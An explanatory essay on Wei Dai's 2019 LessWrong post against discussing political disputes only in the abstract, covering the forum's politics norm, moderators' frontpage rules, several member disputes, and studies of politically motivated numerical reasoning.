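# Wei Dai's "Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues" and the politics norm on LessWrong

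## LessWrong's norm against politics and the exchange that led to the post

On 18 December 2019, Wei Dai published *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues* on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Dai argued that people who discuss a political dispute only in general terms may generalize from it wrongly, and that others cannot catch the mistake if the dispute itself is not mentioned. In a closing parenthesis, he also suggested that LessWrong relax its politics norm, a custom of discouraging political discussion that had developed over the previous decade and that his intended readers knew well.

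Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, launched LessWrong in February 2009. Its first readers came from Overcoming Bias, a group blog where he and the economist Robin Hanson had been writing since 2006. Yudkowsky also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. According to LessWrong's New User's Guide, he started the forum partly in the hope that better reasoning would help people think about AI. Many members came to see advanced AI as an existential risk (x-risk), meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Readers vote on posts and comments, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Votes from users with high karma count for more.

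Dai is a computer engineer who wrote Crypto++, a cryptography library, and in 1998 proposed b-money, an electronic cash scheme that the Bitcoin white paper cites. He had argued with Yudkowsky, Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom on a mailing list before LessWrong existed, and by 2019 he was a longtime member of the forum.

### Yudkowsky's advice and what members made of it

The norm takes its slogan from Yudkowsky's *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007), a short essay first published on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky began by claiming that being on the wrong side of a political argument could get our ancestors killed, and that people still bring instincts from that time to arguments about the minimum wage. He said they treat arguments as soldiers. Once they know their side, they back every argument for it and attack every argument against it, because anything else feels like treason. He gave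 no evidence for the evolutionary explanation and called the reasons obvious. His advice does not depend very heavily on that explanation, since most readers will have seen the behaviour themselves.

That advice was mostly about examples. A writer making a point about science or rationality should avoid examples from current politics, and a writer whose point is about politics can use Louis XVI. Yudkowsky's example of bad practice was a standard problem in nonmonotonic reasoning, the branch of AI that deals with conclusions a reasoner may have to withdraw on learning more. Given that all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, is Nixon a pacifist? Any two conflicting generalisations would have worked, but these stir up partisan feeling in students who are trying to learn logic, and may make Republican students feel unwelcome in the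 field.

Yudkowsky did not call for a ban on discussing politics. He wrote that he was not asking people to be apolitical, and that anyone whose topic is the attempt to keep evolution out of schools should discuss it, without blaming the whole Republican Party. But he went further in one sentence, calling politics "a terrible domain in which to learn rationality, or discuss rationality", unless everyone present is already rational. Since the forum's purpose was to learn and discuss rationality, members could use that sentence to justify a much broader rule.

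In January 2012, a member called thomblake posted *"Politics is the mind-killer" is the mind-killer*, which described "unintentional creep" away from the original essay's intent and proposed relaxing the norm somewhat. Thomblake argued that if a post was really about politics and bore directly on rationality, readers should not vote it down with the slogan as their only reason. Politics would stay off-topic under most other posts, and political activists who dropped by could be sent to a special thread or a separate forum. Thomblake was unsure how far the drift had gone and said it might be limited to a few people, "myself included", who had taken the essay too far.

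The replies suggest that the norm had gone further than that. One commenter called the taboo one of the best things about the site. Another agreed with thomblake about what Yudkowsky had meant but still endorsed the broader norm, describing it as a scale of rising penalties that gave respected members more leeway. This commenter thought LessWrong could still discuss politics if it really needed to, for example if the US Congress were considering a bill to regulate research on "friendly" AI. A third complained that a vocal part of the membership treated even feminism, the purpose of juries, and democracy versus authoritarianism as off limits.

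In *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples* (2021), a LessWrong moderator attributed the drift to people remembering and repeating only the title of Yudkowsky's essay. The moderator broke the essay into four claims, three of them specific pieces of advice, and said that what remained was "a vague norm about avoiding politics at all". A commenter added that the slogan caught on partly because it is more polite to tell newcomers that politics kills minds in general than to tell them they aren't up to discussing it.

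### Three reasons for the norm

Members defended the norm on three grounds, and they often ran them together.

Yudkowsky uses the Nixon case to argue that a political example distracts readers from the lesson and may drive some of them off. A writer can easily avoid this by picking another example. The argument does not count against discussions whose subject is politics.

A more serious worry is that politics makes people reason worse, including people who reason well about everything else. Yudkowsky had in mind scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work but lose that ability once there are two sides to support. A commenter under thomblake's post added that public argument in a democracy helps decide what the law will forbid, so anyone with something at stake has a sensible motive not to challenge an ally's bad argument. For example, if a Roman crowd is wondering whether some birds are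 a sign that Jupiter no longer wants heretics thrown to the lions, a person who wants to save the heretics will do better to agree about the birds than to argue with the crowd about augury. The commenter's opponent accepted the tactic but warned that people who defend their allies' false claims may end up believing them. This worry counts against political discussion itself, though less so if people can learn to do it better.

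The last worry is about whom political discussion attracts. In 2015 a contributor distinguished the effect of politics on a fixed group of people from its effect on the group's membership. Even if every current member could discuss an election calmly, the contributor argued, the discussion would draw in newcomers with the habits of ordinary political debate, and an open forum can absorb only so many of them. The contributor doubted that LessWrong could have just slightly more politics, and thought the choice was between politics in every thread and as little as the site could manage. *Mind-Killer*, a page that Vladimir Nesov started on the community's wiki, described a similar fear that partisans would come to the site to recruit.

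The evidence for this was thin. Some readers of the 2015 post had not noticed an influx of people who only wanted to argue politics, and its author agreed that LessWrong did not have that problem. But this shows little, because the norm was in force at the time and may have kept such people away.

The wiki page's editors at one stage wrote that LessWrong "does not concern itself with" particular political disputes, and later softened this to "tries to avoid". They described discussing the skills of conflict reduction in the abstract as "appropriate and encouraged", so the norm also pointed people towards the general version of whatever they wanted to talk about.

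### Frontpage and personal blog

By 2019 the site's team had turned much of the norm into a question of where a post appears on LessWrong. Visitors see the frontpage by default, and moderators choose its posts by stricter criteria. Every other post stays on its author's personal blog, which is also part of the site.

The team drew up LessWrong's *Frontpage Posting and Commenting Guidelines* in September 2017, during the trial of a rebuilt site. They listed "hot-button political issues" among the things to keep to a minimum, but not among those that were off limits, such as threats, doxxing and spam. They reasoned that hot-button issues spread fast and crowd out other topics, and that strong feelings make agreement and practice harder. They also thought such issues often arise from news that nobody will care about in a few years. In support, they cited Yudkowsky's line about politics being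 a terrible place to learn rationality. This was a small instance of the drift thomblake had noticed, since a sentence from an essay mainly about choosing examples now helped to decide the choice of topics. The team did not define "hot-button" and asked members to use their judgement. Members could still write what they liked on their personal blogs.

LessWrong's June 2019 FAQ described much the same arrangement. A frontpage post had to be broadly relevant to the site's interests, timeless, and an attempt "to explain not persuade". Divisive topics generally went on personal blogs. To find a personal post, a reader had to tick a box on the homepage, open the list of all posts, visit the author's profile, or see it in the feed of recent comments. Moderators sometimes hid political threads from that feed so that they would not be the first thing newcomers saw. One moderator described the aim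 as soft pressure that did not prevent anyone from talking.

Another moderator explained the thinking in *Brief comment on frontpage/personal distinction*, after moving a post off the frontpage and getting some pushback. The post was about the LessWrong community, not party politics, but the same rule covered both. The moderator wrote that readers needed one place where they could expect to find no internal or political discussion, and that the post's quality was not the issue. The moderator suggested that the author put the general model in a frontpage post and apply it to the community in a separate personal post. This was reasonable advice, but it gave the general version of an idea a larger audience than the case that had prompted it.

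Posts on a personal blog didn't have to meet the frontpage criteria, but karma worked the same way in both places. One member expected an unpopular political post to be heavily downvoted wherever it appeared, and a moderator replied that the site still used a single karma tally mostly for technical reasons.

### The thread about social justice

Votes set off the exchange that led to Dai's post. In December 2019 a member tried to steelman social justice, or make the strongest case for it. One reader understood the argument to be that dismissing the fears behind social justice may only strengthen them, so some requests that look unreasonable may not be. Other readers connected this with trigger warnings and safe spaces.

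Dai upvoted the post, raising its karma from 6 to 9. When he looked again, it had fallen to −5, and he could find no strong new criticism that explained the drop. He asked what had happened. He also gave the post a strong upvote, which carries extra weight, because his question would not appear in the recent comments feed while the post's score was negative.

A user called romeostevensit replied, and Dai later quoted the reply at the start of *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*. romeostevensit wrote that conversations like this one attract people who aren't interested in arguing in good faith, and that it would be better to hold them "one abstraction level up", where people can discuss the pattern without mentioning a belief like social justice. romeostevensit had not downvoted the post, so this is only a possible explanation for the downvotes.

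Dai called the worry reasonable and suggested limiting who could see political posts. He wrote that talking at the meta level was good too, but "at some point x-risk people have to start discussing object-level politics", and they needed somewhere to practise. His reason, given elsewhere in the thread, was that concern about existential risk would come into conflict with other value systems as it spread. Dai made this prediction before he had thought of the argument about abstraction, and either could be true without the other.

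The object level is the particular dispute, here whether it is reasonable to ask for a trigger warning. The meta level is the general principle or pattern, stated without naming the dispute that prompted it, such as when a group should grant a request if it does not accept the grounds. In the exchange, romeostevensit preferred to discuss general questions of this kind and leave social justice out.

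Part of the thread would have been hard to conduct that way. One commenter predicted that advocates might bring social justice into every school subject, and another called this unlikely and more than a little conspiratorial. Someone then produced a school district's plans to create ethnic studies versions of its courses, including mathematics, and to have every high school student take at least one a year. The sceptic conceded the facts but still expected social justice to stop being central to political conflict. The norm still influenced this exchange, as the person who had supplied the plans doubted that LessWrong was a good place for a big object-level discussion.

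It was also unclear which general question the dispute was an instance of. One commenter replied that concessions sometimes encourage people to demand more, which makes it a problem about bargaining. Another argued that a safe space for one person is often unsafe for someone else, so the answer depends on who decides what counts as harm. Others thought the post had missed the part of social justice that deals with inequality between groups. Any of these could have become a respectable abstract post, but a reader who saw only that post, with no mention of social justice, would probably not have noticed what it left out. Within days Dai was calling this danger "premature abstraction", which means fixing the general terms of a dispute before the people discussing it have checked them against the particular case.

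## Premature abstraction and the argument against it

In *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*, Dai objected to a norm of discussing political issues only at the meta level. He did not object to general principles. His argument has five premises.

1. Finding the right abstraction for a dispute takes work, and people do that work by trying out general descriptions against the case.
2. Readers who cannot see the case cannot share the work, and they cannot catch mistakes in it.
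3. People often take up a political issue because they already have a strong intuition about it. Once they settle on an abstraction, they build an argument inside it that leads to the verdict they started with.
4. If they leave the case out, other people will find this rationalisation much harder to detect.
5. The general debate then stalls. One side keeps defending a weak argument because it feels strongly about the case, and this can happen even when its verdict on the case is correct.

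Dai concluded that a meta-only norm directly encourages hidden agendas. He credited the idea to a conversation he linked to but did not describe.

The people Dai had in mind when he wrote of hidden agendas are sincere. They believe that their general argument explains their intuition. They leave out the specific case because the norm requires them to, so readers may never learn that there is one, or which side the writer is on.

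Premises 1 and 2 would hold even if nobody had a stake in politics, since a careful and neutral person can still generalise badly from a single case. They are enough to support Dai's complaint about wasted effort, but his conclusion about hidden agendas also depends on premise 3, for which he gave no evidence. His readers were unlikely to object to that premise, because it is very close to Yudkowsky's remark that people treat arguments as soldiers, which members had used for years as a reason to keep politics off the site. Dai accepted the psychology but drew a different lesson from it, that people still care how a dispute comes out after they stop naming it.

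### An invented dispute over an allotment

In an invented case, an allotment association requires its members to cultivate their plots or give them up. Ruth breaks her leg in March, and by August bindweed covers her plot. Fourteen people are waiting for a plot, and Colin, who is first in line, has waited four years. Should the committee take Ruth's plot away?

Two different questions fairly describe what happened. Colin might ask whether a group should apply a rule that all its members accepted, even when the result is hard on one of them. Most people would say yes, at least as a default, and Ruth would lose her plot. Her friends might ask whether a group should punish a member for something she couldn't help. Most people would say no to that, so she would keep it.

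Now suppose Colin posts an essay about agreed rules on a forum where nobody may mention allotments. His readers can discuss rules and exceptions, but they can't point out that the member had a broken leg, or that he is next in line for her plot. Suppose also that the committee gave another member a year's grace last summer because of a bad back. Neither description includes this. Anyone who knew it would probably say the real question is whether the committee treats similar members alike, but nobody on the forum can suggest that.

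Colin may even be right about the plot. Perhaps Ruth has told people she is tired of gardening and won't be back. But his essay doesn't mention this, so when readers come up with rules that plainly deserve exceptions, he loses the argument without changing his mind. They find him stubborn, while he thinks they are quibbling.

### Other complaints about abstraction in politics

Two other essays contain complaints that are easy to confuse with Dai's. In *Politics is way too meta* (2021), Rob Bensinger argued that political discussion spends too little time on object-level questions. His main example was Hillary Clinton's email server. Object-level questions about it include whether Clinton sent classified information through it and how likely attackers were to obtain that information. Meta questions include how much voters care and how much reporters will cover the story. Bensinger worried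 that constant talk about other people's reactions can cause good ideas to fail, because calling a proposal politically infeasible makes people more nervous about supporting it.

Everyone in a discussion of that kind knows that the subject is Clinton's email, even though they neglect the case itself. Dai was worried about people who argue over a principle and never say what prompted them. The two concerns overlap somewhat, since Bensinger also counted arguments about abstract principle as more meta than arguments about concrete policies. One reader found Bensinger's essay itself a bit too meta because it made a lot of assertions with little evidence.

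Robin Hanson's *Beware Policy Abstraction*, written soon after a US presidential election, is about voters and regulators. Hanson thinks people more easily turn an issue into a cultural fight when they frame it abstractly. For example, IVF was hotly contested when it first became feasible, but the debate faded as people gained experience with it. He also thinks regulation works better when it responds to a record of actual problems than when it tries to prevent imagined ones, and he lists nuclear power, genetic engineering and AI among the failures of preventive regulation. His remedy is futarchy, a system of decision markets in which people would have to translate their concerns into statistics that can be measured afterwards.

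LessWrong's members used abstraction to calm political arguments, but if Hanson is right, it can make them more heated. However, his abstract issues, such as structural racism, still go by their political names, so they are poor evidence about what happens when people also leave out the names.

### The 2009 dispute about offence

Dai's evidence was a quarrel on LessWrong in 2009. It started when someone commented that most people on the site didn't value status enough, and that the men especially didn't value the sex with extremely attractive women that money and status would get them. Some members found this and other comments offensive. Others said the comments weren't offensive or that they couldn't see why anyone would think so.

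Three members tried to explain the offence before Dai did. Alicorn thought people take offence at being thought of, talked about or treated as non-persons. orthonormal blamed behavioural analyses that put the reader in the group under study and the writer outside it. Yudkowsky thought the problem was that the writer had excluded some readers from the intended audience. Members proposed remedies based on each explanation.

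In *The Nature of Offense* (2009), Dai wrote that each explanation seemed partly true, but that the remedies felt arbitrary and unfair without a general theory. He listed other things people often find offensive, such as using vulgar language in the wrong setting, omitting someone's title, insulting someone's intelligence or ancestry, and joking at someone's expense. He thought the common element was status. On his theory, people give offence by implying that a person or group has or should have low status, and take offence to defend against that implication.

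Dai then checked whether status accounted for the earlier explanations. A non-person clearly has low status. Researchers usually rank above the people they study, and anyone who analyses another person's behaviour, even casually, presumes to have more insight than that person. A writer who excludes some readers marks them as outsiders, who typically rank below insiders. Finally, he argued that the comment that had started the quarrel seemed to treat women as sex objects instead of potential romantic partners, and that the two differ greatly in status.

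Commenters soon objected that status did not fully explain why people take offence. One pointed out that people also take offence to raise their own status, and that some look for things to be offended by. Another thought "status" itself still needed explaining, and suggested that people take offence when someone's attitude might lead others to think they have a disadvantageous trait, of which low status is only one example. A defender of the theory replied that this commenter's examples were all about status, which made the theory easier to defend but somewhat harder to test. Someone, probably Dai, then agreed that the theory was "probably too simple", but argued that writers would find a simple theory easier to apply.

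Ten years later, Dai described this as the progress members needed to "settle upon the right abstraction". That is generous, given the concession. It is also hard to say how much having the case in view helped them, because nobody held the same debate without it. Dai arrived at the idea of status by comparing titles, insults and jokes, none of which came from the quarrel. His critics also drew mostly on offence they had seen or could imagine elsewhere. Offence is a common experience, so readers could bring their own cases. They needed the original comment for the narrower task of judging whether a theory explained why that comment had caused so much trouble. Premise 2 is more convincing where a dispute depends on facts that no outsider would guess, like the year's grace for a bad back.

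### Kosoy's complaint and Davis's disclosure

A later dispute is a better test because members did keep the political case out of sight. In May 2019, seven months before Dai's post, Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, complained about how another member, Zack M. Davis, brought up his special interest. Scott Garrabrant, also an AI researcher, had written a post explaining that a "yes" carries no information if the answer could never have been "no". Davis commented that this applies to categories too, since redefining a category to include an item you want in it makes the category less useful. He did not name a political case, but on a separate blog he wrote about transgender issues and argued that nobody can settle whether trans women are women just by choosing a definition.

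Kosoy objected that Davis always did this in an abstract way "that doesn't allow discussing the actual object level question". She felt attacked and unable to defend herself. She understood the norm to rule out discussing the case, and she couldn't answer at the general level because she thought the mistake was in applying the reasoning to this case, for which it was the wrong model. She had this difficulty even though she knew the case, whereas Dai's premise 2 is about readers who don't.

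A moderator told her that she could write about politics on her personal blog. Davis suggested that she write a general post about the kind of problem his reasoning does not apply to, and guessed that she had in mind things like money and Christmas, which exist only because everyone agrees they do. Such a post might have been interesting, but readers would then have had two plausible general arguments and no way to discuss which of them fitted gender.

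In a better defence, Davis asked members to imagine people treating posts about minimum description length, a formal relative of Occam's razor, as attacks on Christians because atheists often use the razor to argue against God. A Christian reader might well be annoyed to learn why the author was so interested in the topic, but the statistics would be just as sound. Davis was right about this, and Dai's argument doesn't require readers to reject a principle because of its author's motives. The problem arises when readers apply the principle to a case they haven't discussed. One commenter suggested that writers should disclose when one belief is "sponsored by another belief", as they would disclose financial ties.

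Davis later recalled in *if clarity seems like death to them* that the thread became such a trainwreck that moderators moved the comments to their own post. He considered the exchange a victory, judging by the votes and what people said. Much of the argument was about whether members may object to a claim because of its consequences, which took the discussion even further from the case.

In December 2020, a year after Dai's post, Davis wrote in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context for My Philosophy of Language Agenda* that he had been blogging about language because he thought many people were getting it wrong for political convenience, specifically around transgender issues. He called his earlier post "Where to Draw the Boundaries?" a "stealth reply" to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander and a Twitter thread by Yudkowsky. He had quoted or paraphrased them without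 attribution so that he could answer the philosophy and leave out the politics. Davis said he was posting the containment thread to allay concerns about premature abstraction, and he kept it off the frontpage.

This is good evidence for premise 4. A reader of the earlier post who didn't recognise the paraphrases had no way of knowing that Davis was replying to anyone. A moderator described much the same effect in another discussion, saying that an abstract post seemed "fairly innocuous" to anyone unaware of the political dispute behind it and "fairly blatant" to anyone who knew. Another moderator was less troubled, arguing that people have all kinds of odd motives for writing and that it is better to ask whether a post helps with problems in general than to try to judge why someone wrote it.

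The disclosure did help with at least one disagreement. A commenter argued that "women" can reasonably name the people who want others to treat them as women. Davis agreed, as long as the context made the meaning clear, and said his real complaint was that a dominant faction did not want to let anyone separate the two senses. The commenter then decided that the example they had been arguing about from one of Davis's philosophical posts was a red herring. Much of their disagreement was about how other people behave in arguments, which they could hardly have discovered by discussing categories in general. But another commenter used the thread to accuse supporters of a contested theory about trans women's motives of being "terrible trolls", a kind of dispute Davis had kept out of the philosophy posts.

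### Essays on Principle X

Under Dai's post, a commenter who was apparently Raemon, one of the site's moderators, described a similar pattern in disputes among nearby organisations and communities concerned with existential risk and rationality. In the commenter's example, Alice and Bob disagree and talk for a while, then Alice decides that Bob doesn't understand Principle X and writes a long post about it. The post is usually useful, but Principle X usually wasn't what they disagreed about. The commenter named several people who had done this but didn't look up the details, and acknowledged that the comment was therefore an example of the same habit.

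Participants then discussed whether such essays change minds anyway. If Alice is worried about a rock and Bob about a hard place, her essay on the rock may still persuade him that it matters more than he thought. One participant found this true of some authors, but reacted to another author's posts by thinking that this was "literally the same post" the participant would have written for the other side. Such a post can't do much to settle a dispute, because both sides already agree with it.

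These are impressions, since nobody counted essays. They still suggest a limit to what Dai's remedy could achieve, because Alice knows the case and picks the wrong principle anyway. She needed Bob to correct her before she started writing. If she published the case alongside the principle, he could at least correct her afterwards, where her readers would see it.

### The moderators' election notice

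LessWrong's moderators took a different view in *Mod Notice about Election Discussion*, published on 29 January 2020, six weeks after Dai's post. The moderator who wrote it borrowed an image from an essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, in which politics is a swarm of locusts that comes every four years. Nobody can defeat the swarm, but people can keep some areas clear until it passes. Members could still write about the US presidential election on their personal blogs, but the moderators might hide those posts from the home page, the recent discussion feed and the page that lists all posts. Readers could subscribe to a particular author to be sure of seeing everything that author posted.

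The moderator gave three reasons, two of which were about membership. The moderator shared the old worry about whom political talk attracts, and feared that such talk would drive away people who disliked politics or were anxious about their reputations. The third reason was nearly the opposite of Dai's argument, although the notice linked to his post. The moderator argued that political examples make it harder to discuss politics and to find abstractions that everyone accepts, and that leaving the examples out avoids both problems.

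One reader was confused by this, since examples normally make a discussion clearer. A moderator answered with an example about ice cream flavours. Suppose you want to say that political factions often form around beliefs about facts, where you might have expected differences in morals or taste. You could describe one faction that thinks vanilla causes cancer and another that thinks it doesn't, where the underlying difference may be whether they trust research funded by agribusiness. You might have expected the factions to divide over whether they prefer strawberry or vanilla. The moderator had a real political example in mind but expected readers to argue about which faction was right, or which could claim LessWrong as its territory. The reader accepted that invented examples are better for discussing abstract patterns, and said that the phrase "discuss politics" had made them think of elections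 and policies.

The moderators were denying premise 1. They thought a group could find the right abstraction without the political case, and would do better without it. But the ice cream example doesn't support this very well. The moderator started from a real case, decided what mattered about it, and invented factions that differed in just that way. Readers can't use those factions to find out whether the real ones disagree about facts or about morals. An invented example is a good way to explain an abstraction someone has already got right. Readers may also agree on an abstraction more easily when they can't see the case, but that could be because they can't see what is wrong with the abstraction.

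The moderator's prediction about how readers would behave is harder to dismiss. Dai argued that people need the case to check an abstraction, but he did not show that people who have the case will use it for that. They may well prefer to fight over the verdict. Members did some checking in 2009. In the comments on Davis's thread, one exchange identified the real disagreement and another went straight to accusations of trolling.

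Another reader thought the notice didn't go far enough and that the site should also exclude abstractions whose best examples are political. This reader argued that an abstraction prompted by a political case will either bring the politics in by association or be much less interesting to discuss. Dai would probably have agreed that such abstractions depend on their examples, but he wanted members to be able to discuss the examples.

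Two commenters couldn't remember any earlier swarm of locusts on LessWrong. A moderator replied that at the previous election there had been no personal blogs and "basically just a ban" on politics, though someone else remembered only an implicit norm that people followed voluntarily. One reader asked the moderators to keep a public list of the posts they hid, saying that without it nobody could tell whether the site had fought off a swarm or the swarm had gone elsewhere.

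## The dispute over relaxing the norm

In his post, Dai proposed relaxing the politics norm but said he wouldn't fully defend the proposal there. He admitted that it carried risks and drawbacks, and invited objections. At least two objectors accepted his argument about abstraction. One gave him "+1" for pointing out an important problem and "-1" for the proposal, and wanted members to try it somewhere far away where they wouldn't damage anything important. The other agreed that purely meta-level discussion has a real limitation, but strongly opposed any object-level politics on LessWrong.

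Dai argued that the norm has a drawback, but he didn't estimate how large it is or compare it with the harm that political discussion might do to a forum that has other purposes. Someone could consistently accept all five of his premises and still think that a quiet site is worth a few bad abstractions.

Dai wrote that members could come up with various safeguards and could restore the norm if things went badly wrong. A commenter asked what the safeguards were. Dai had suggested some a few days earlier in the thread about social justice, replying to a reader who had given up political forums on Reddit because of the unhappiness they caused. Dai suggested that LessWrong could put political posts in a separate section or tag them so that people could filter them out. He also suggested showing such posts only to logged-in users who had enough karma or moderator approval.

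A tag would probably have satisfied that reader but would do nothing about outsiders. The karma threshold better addresses the old worry about membership, since people who join only to argue about politics would not see the posts. But it would also exclude some newcomers who know a lot about the case, which is awkward for Dai, who wanted everyone to share the work of finding the right abstraction. Restoring the norm would stop the discussion but wouldn't repair any damage to the site's reputation.

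### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worried about his reputation. He wanted to talk about AI safety on LessWrong without people associating him with political opinions he might not share, and he thought readers would do so whether or not the association was accurate.

Dai agreed that this was probably a dealbreaker for many people, "maybe even me", unless members could find a way around it. But he thought they needed a solution other than silence, because he still expected the conflict over existential risk that he had predicted in the earlier thread. He asked how it would work out well if members were still politically naive by then. He said the question wasn't entirely rhetorical and that he wanted to hear from anyone who could see things ending well with the norm in place.

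Hubinger suggested discussing politics offline, though he recognised that this is difficult for people who live outside places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where many community members live. Dai asked how much AI safety progress would slow if researchers could discuss it only in person, with no journals, conferences or blogs. Hubinger thought it would slow a good deal, but that politics was different. In his view, people trying to win an argument rarely get closer to the truth, and online discussion easily turns into that kind of argument. Researchers can sometimes avoid this by staying academic and away from hot-button issues, but he thought that was basically impossible when discussing politics.

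Dai offered the 2009 dispute about offence as a counterexample, since members had made much of their progress online. Hubinger asked whether AI safety had needed that debate, and bet that it had tainted the field by association. Dai conceded that in the short term the debate was at least a distraction and may have tainted AI safety, though he had no personal knowledge of that. He still thought it was probably good in the long run, because members came to understand how people give and take offence and so avoided later quarrels.

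Nobody produced evidence about those later quarrels. One commenter gave a little evidence for Hubinger's side, saying they had stopped mentioning LessWrong in real life largely because of its political baggage. They had no particular problem with the debates themselves, but thought they gave outsiders too much to cherry-pick. This is one person's experience, but it is exactly what Hubinger feared. Dai accepted that taint by association was a big problem and said he didn't yet know what to do about it. He had brought up 2009 only to argue that online political discussion would be worth having if members could solve that problem.

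If people discussed a case offline and later published only the principle, others would also not see the case behind it. Dai doubted that in-person conversations, even if they went well, could spread ideas widely enough to solve the political problems around existential risk.

Discussions held in private may not stay private. In a later thread, someone proposed meeting in a room with all recording devices off and agreeing not to repeat anything said there. Another commenter, who had attended a meeting with that rule, said the organiser later brought up people's remarks in public to pressure them into changing their behaviour.

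### A separate site, or a political party

The commenter who accepted Dai's point about meta-level discussion feared that political discussion might attract people who wanted to control it and had much more power than a few hostile readers. The commenter argued that LessWrong had so far escaped because it had no strategic value to anyone with a political agenda. The commenter credited this to the slogan about mind-killing, Yudkowsky's "terrible PR" and Google's suggestion of "lesswrong cult" to people who typed in the site's name. The commenter favoured a separate website, with usernames that were hard to trace back to LessWrong, so that members could cut all ties if it went wrong.

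This would protect the forum better than a tag would, but it would also make agendas easier to hide, because LessWrong's readers could not tell which political disputes its writers were involved in elsewhere.

Something like the separate site already existed. Readers of Scott Alexander's blog had a forum on Reddit, which first confined arguments about the culture war to a single thread and later moved the thread to its own forum, r/TheMotte. One commenter took this as a warning, and another thought members should study it before trying anything similar. A third, after a quick look at the posts there, thought the rationalist community would have been no more wrong on any major issue without them. Though based only on that quick look, this is a fair challenge to Dai, who expected political discussion to produce understanding that people could use elsewhere.

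Another critic said Dai had set up a false choice between discussing politics on LessWrong and knowing nothing about it. People learn politics by taking part, the critic argued, and members could join a party, work for a member of parliament for a few months or help in a national campaign. Dai replied that they needed both participation and discussion. After observing politics in practice, he wanted to work out why things had happened and whether the patterns would continue, and he found this much easier with other people's help. He had joined places where he could do or observe politics, but he thought the people there lacked the background needed to discuss it, in subjects such as Bayesian epistemology, game theory and signalling theory. Political scientists routinely use game theory, so he may have been looking in the wrong places.

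### Experiments with numerate partisans

Dai guessed that LessWrong could handle political discussion better than a typical Reddit forum. This assumes that people who reason well in general also reason fairly well about politics, but one well-known experiment suggests they may do worse.

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave 1,111 American adults a small table of invented results to interpret. Some participants saw a table about whether rashes got better or worse with a skin cream. Others saw one about whether crime went up or down in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The numbers were the same in every table, but the researchers swapped the column headings so that half the tables favoured the cream or the ban and half counted against it.

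In one version, crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in 75. In the cities without a ban, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. Many people see that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the ban increased crime. But crime rose in about 75% of the cities with a ban and about 84% of those without one, so the correct answer is that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban. Overall, 59% of participants got their problem wrong.

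The researchers also tested numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. In the top tenth, 75% got the skin cream problem right, but only 57% got the gun ban problem right. On the gun problem, partisans were more likely to be right when the correct answer suited their politics. The researchers estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy. They thought that numerate people who disliked the obvious answer had worked through the numbers and found that it was wrong, while those who liked it had accepted it without checking.

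If this is right, LessWrong's members, who are probably more numerate than most people, have a particular reason to be careful. But the estimate of 20 extra points had a margin of error of 16 either way, and later researchers have mostly failed to find the effect.

The best test so far is by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They preregistered the study, publishing their plan in advance, and gave the same numbers to 2,355 people from a panel designed to represent the US population. Participants saw one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their political identity. Numeracy helped just as much when the answer was unwelcome as when it was welcome. On gun control alone, the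 bias appeared among the less numerate half and was close to zero among the more numerate half. This is the reverse of the original pattern, but the difference between the halves was not statistically significant.

Stagnaro and colleagues counted ten independent replications before their own study. One had found the original effect, six had not and three had mixed results. They classed a preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues as mixed. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues listed Persson's study among several that again found lower accuracy on polarised topics, but they wrote that the extra bias among numerate people had not replicated.

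People's opinions on an issue don't always match their party's. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, tested 1,000 adults recruited online. They found the effect when they grouped participants by prior beliefs about gun control, but saw no sign of it when they grouped them by political identity. Stagnaro and colleagues also checked prior beliefs, in a larger and more representative sample, and did not find the effect.

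Members' skill with numbers probably doesn't make them worse at politics and may well help, but it doesn't remove the bias. The experiments also tested individuals reading a table alone, whereas on a forum somebody would probably work out the percentages and post them. Gustafsson and colleagues tested something similar. They asked people about the effect of allowing Muslim prayer rooms on support for extremism, and found that adding the percentages to the table greatly reduced the bias, while explaining how to calculate them reduced it only slightly. Forum members might be less willing to trust percentages from an opponent, though.

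### What counts as politics

Hubinger had assumed that members could tell politics apart from subjects like AI safety. One commenter denied that there is any principled way to do this, because hot-button issues vary with place and time. Astronomy was political in Rome in 1632, the year Galileo published the dialogue for which the Inquisition tried him, but not in Berkeley in 2019. The commenter argued that habits of thought that fail on topics that seem political in Berkeley would also have failed on whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and doubted that they would be good enough to align advanced AI in 2039.

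Someone replied that this might be a fine argument about a superhuman AI, but that human thinking depends heavily on whatever structure people can find or make up. If members replaced the word "politics" with a careful definition of bad discussion, they would spend a lot of time analysing it and avoid roughly the same topics as with a crude rule of thumb.

The rule of thumb may be good enough for deciding which threads to allow, but it is less helpful when a question essential to a field becomes political. A Roman society that avoided discussing the motion of the Earth could have made progress in optics, but it would have struggled with astronomy. Avoiding politics would also leave the community poorly equipped to handle political questions that arose within it. One commenter gave the example of harassment claims, which members may judge differently depending on their views on feminism, but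 wasn't sure that discussion would improve their decisions.

### The calculator that may not show 13

Zack Davis answered Hubinger in a post, *Free Speech and Triskaidekaphobic Calculators*. Triskaidekaphobia is the fear of the number 13. Davis imagined people intensely pressuring a manufacturer to make a calculator that does correct arithmetic but never displays 13. The simplest way to build one is to make an ordinary calculator and add a rule that displays something else when the answer is 13. Building this calculator therefore takes more work than building an ordinary one, and Davis thought that someone who didn't understand arithmetic would fail to build it.

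He thought it was likewise easier to build a research community that reasons correctly than one that reasons correctly but never contradicts the Pope, because members of the second have to reach the right answers and also discard every step the Pope dislikes. He added that people able to solve AI alignment should be able to work out the psychology of offence, just as a calculator that can add 1423 and 1389 can add 6 and 7.

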